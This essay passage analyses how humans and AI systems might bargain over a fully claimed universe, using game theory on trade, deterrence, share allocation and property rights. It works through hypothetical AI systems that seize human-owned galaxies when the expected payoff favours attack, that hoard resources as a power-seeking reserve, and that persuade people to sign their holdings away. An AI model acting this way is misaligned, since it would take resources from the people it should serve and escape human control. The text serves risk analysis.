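Humans could still have something to offer AI systems that do every job better, because the gains from trade depend on how much each side gives up to do a job. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib illustrates it with an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. The AI is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers, but it can't use the chips that run its repair robots to find primes. It might trade with people for the repairs instead, perhaps offering a vaccine that it could design with almost no effort.

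Salib admitted that this might not last. If conditions changed so that no trade benefited both sides, the argument would offer humans no protection. He expects useful trade to continue for much longer than most people think, but he said this depends on which resource limits the AI systems and how much of it humans use.

A fully claimed universe looks like a hard case for human–AI bargaining, because the limiting resource is probably matter or energy, which people also need. Suppose a human repair worker uses 100 units of energy a year and a robot doing the same job uses 1. An AI system that has to supply the worker's energy will build the robot instead. It could gain from employing people only if they accepted less energy than they need to live.

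Trade could continue if humans owned galaxies, since they would have territory to sell or lease as well as labour. Suppose humans value a nearby galaxy twice as much as a distant one, and the AI systems value both equally. If humans own a distant galaxy and the AI systems own a nearby one, a swap benefits humans and leaves the AI systems no worse off, so humans can add a small payment that makes both better off. Differences in patience would also create room for trade, for example if humans want energy now and AI systems want it in a trillion years.

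But most such trades happen only once. After each side has the galaxies it prefers, it has less future trade to lose and so less reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on repeated deals, so leases with regular payments would protect humans better than outright sales.

### How much is enough?

The calculations so far assume that each side values every additional galaxy as much as the first. A party might instead want only a fixed amount. If the AI systems have no use for anything beyond 60, humans can have the other 40 without the AI systems losing anything. Fighting would be worth only 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 49 to the AI systems, compared with 60 from peace. Nash's solution gives 60 to the AI systems and 40 to humans, even though humans would still have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a fight.

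Humans who could be satisfied would also be safer, though they would get less. If they want only 1, they will happily accept it and leave the other 99. A share of 1 is still about 200 million galaxies, if all the reachable ones are equally valuable, and the share of 2 that looked poor earlier would be about 400 million. The difference between 2 and 10 may hardly matter to people who care about living well, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good.

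Population growth is the first of two ways a fixed want can become unlimited. Even if each person wants only one star, a population of 8 billion growing by 2 percent a year would outnumber the stars in 200 million galaxies the size of ours after about 1,100 years. A lasting bargain would probably have to limit the number of both people and AI systems that can copy themselves.

The second is fear. An AI system that wants 60 may also want the other 40 as a reserve, so that it can be nearly certain of keeping its 60. Goldstein cites the common argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources. The two sides could then fight over territory that neither needs. A trustworthy guarantee might satisfy a party like this, but not one that always wants more territory for its own sake.

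### Owners who can destroy what they hold

Owners may also be able to deter an attack, if Sandberg is right that they could destroy their galaxies rather than surrender them.

This could protect even a very weak owner. Suppose humans hold 10 and their chance of winning has fallen to 0.02. The AI systems have 90 and expect 93 from attacking, so they attack. If humans will destroy their 10 whenever they are losing, the AI systems expect only 0.98 × 90 − 5 = 83.2 from attacking, so they do better to leave humans alone. Destroying a little over 3 of the 10 would be enough to make an attack unprofitable.

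As the AI systems' advantage grows, humans must be able to destroy more for their threat to deter an attack. If the AI systems were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting, attacking would be worthwhile as long as anything survived, so the threat would work only if humans could destroy all 10.

The threat also has to be believable. Once an attack has begun, the AI systems could offer to let the defenders keep 1 if they surrender. The defenders would probably accept, since 1 is better than nothing, and AI systems that foresaw this would not be deterred. A machine that destroys the territory automatically would solve that problem, but it might go off by accident, or a more capable attacker might disable it. It also would not deter an attacker that wanted to get rid of humans more than it wanted their galaxies.

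If Sandberg is right, though, a fully claimed universe could be peaceful even if nobody enforced the law. Forethought considers a similar possibility, in which defence is so much easier than attack that each star can govern itself without much fear of conquest. Strong defences would also protect owners who were torturing their own residents.

The threat to destroy one's own territory is useful only to those who already hold some and have the technology to destroy it. People who had no share when the frontier closed would have no territory to threaten to destroy.

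### Shares for everyone, or a frontier kept open

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes one way to give everybody a share. It mainly recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue and a supplement on space, people receive claims on resources in space and may sell them, for example in exchange for property on Earth. Rich people could therefore buy up other people's galaxies, but the scenario presents the resulting inequality as tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards.

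Divided equally, the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe come to about 2.5 for each person alive. If all of them together were worth as much as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion, one galaxy would cost $25,000. Many people might sell early at that price, and someone with medical bills might reasonably do so.

A critic of the scenario objected that this would make inequality permanent. On an open frontier, someone who sold too cheaply could claim more land later, or their children could, but in a fully claimed universe there is none left. The critic also thinks extra galaxies are more than luxuries, because usable energy limits how long anyone can live. A person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one.

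The critic compared the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave ordinary citizens shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people soon controlled most of the wealth. One remedy would be to ban people from selling their galaxies, as the law already bans them from selling their organs or selling themselves into slavery. But a ban would also prevent some sales that would have benefited both sides. The scenario's supplement suggests a milder version, a waiting period before anyone can sell.

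The critic's other proposal amounts to keeping a frontier open on purpose. People would now divide only the space within 1,000 light-years of Earth. Later generations would allocate each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, through a competition or some civic process. A related idea in the supplement is to distribute 10 percent of all resources now, another 10 percent in a century, and another 10 percent in a millennium. People could then correct mistakes from one round in the next.

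The roughly 16.5 million shells between Earth and the limit of the reachable universe would last a very long time. But long before this frontier closed, its new shells, too, would become small relative to what had already been claimed. If matter were spread evenly, the hundredth shell would add only about 3 percent to the total, and someone who already owned 1 percent of everything claimed so far would need about a third of that shell to double their holdings.

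Rules for sharing out the shells would also affect behaviour. If each person gets an equal part, groups can gain by having many children or copying themselves. The critic suggested counting copies as one person, but that rule would be hard to apply once the copies had lived apart for a few centuries. And somebody would have to keep everyone out of the unallocated shells, or the fastest ships would take them and the wasteful race would begin again.

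The commitment problem raises a different objection. Waiting helps whoever expects to be stronger later. Poor people might do better in a future round than in one that reflects today's wealth. But if humanity's chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.1 to 0.02, humans as a group should want to settle their share with AI systems as early as possible. One answer might be to fix the division between humans and AI systems first, then leave part of the human share unallocated for later generations.

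### Would anyone respect the titles?

All these plans assume that a claim to a galaxy will still be honored when ships arrive. *dos capital* lists this among the unstated assumptions behind forecasts that successful investors will end up owning galaxies, since those forecasts require private property to be respected indefinitely, on any scale.

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is very unlikely. He argues that property has always depended on someone with the power to defend it, and that superintelligent AI would have more power than any owner or state. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger, and people ignore a dog's claim to a tree it has marked. Lermen thinks AI systems might respect one another's property because fighting among themselves would be damaging, but that this arrangement would not include humans.

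Even an AI that obeyed property law could probably persuade people to sign their galaxies away. A ban on sales would help, as long as the AI respected it. Lermen adds that a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built. He thinks investors shouldn't count on owning galaxies, whether AI turns out well or badly.

One reply is that AI systems may be built to follow human law and their developers' instructions. If that works, property law could survive as other institutions have, because nobody powerful had both the wish and the time to replace it. This seems possible, but the outcome would then depend less on bargaining than on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Humans would keep their galaxies because the AI systems wanted them to, even if the systems could easily take them.

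Another reply comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who showed that respect for ownership can arise between animals without any law. Suppose two equally strong animals compete for something worth 10, and the loser of a fight ends up 30 worse off. If both always fight, each gets an average of (10 − 30)/2 = −10. If both leave the prize to whoever arrived first, each gets 5 on average, because each is first half the time. An animal that ignores the rule does worse among others that follow it.

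The result depends on the rivals being about equally strong. An AI that beats humans 98 percent of the time would have an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2 from attacking a human owner, so the rule would protect AI systems from each other but not humans from AI. This is close to Lermen's prediction.

Humans might still benefit from the rule if AI systems could not easily make an exception for them. An AI that seized a human galaxy would show the others that it ignores titles when it can get away with it, and they might arm against it or stop trading with it. That danger would be greater if human and AI claims were mixed, with both having financed, leased or borrowed against the same galaxies. Seizing a human's galaxy would then also mean taking something from another AI system, which might be strong enough to resist.
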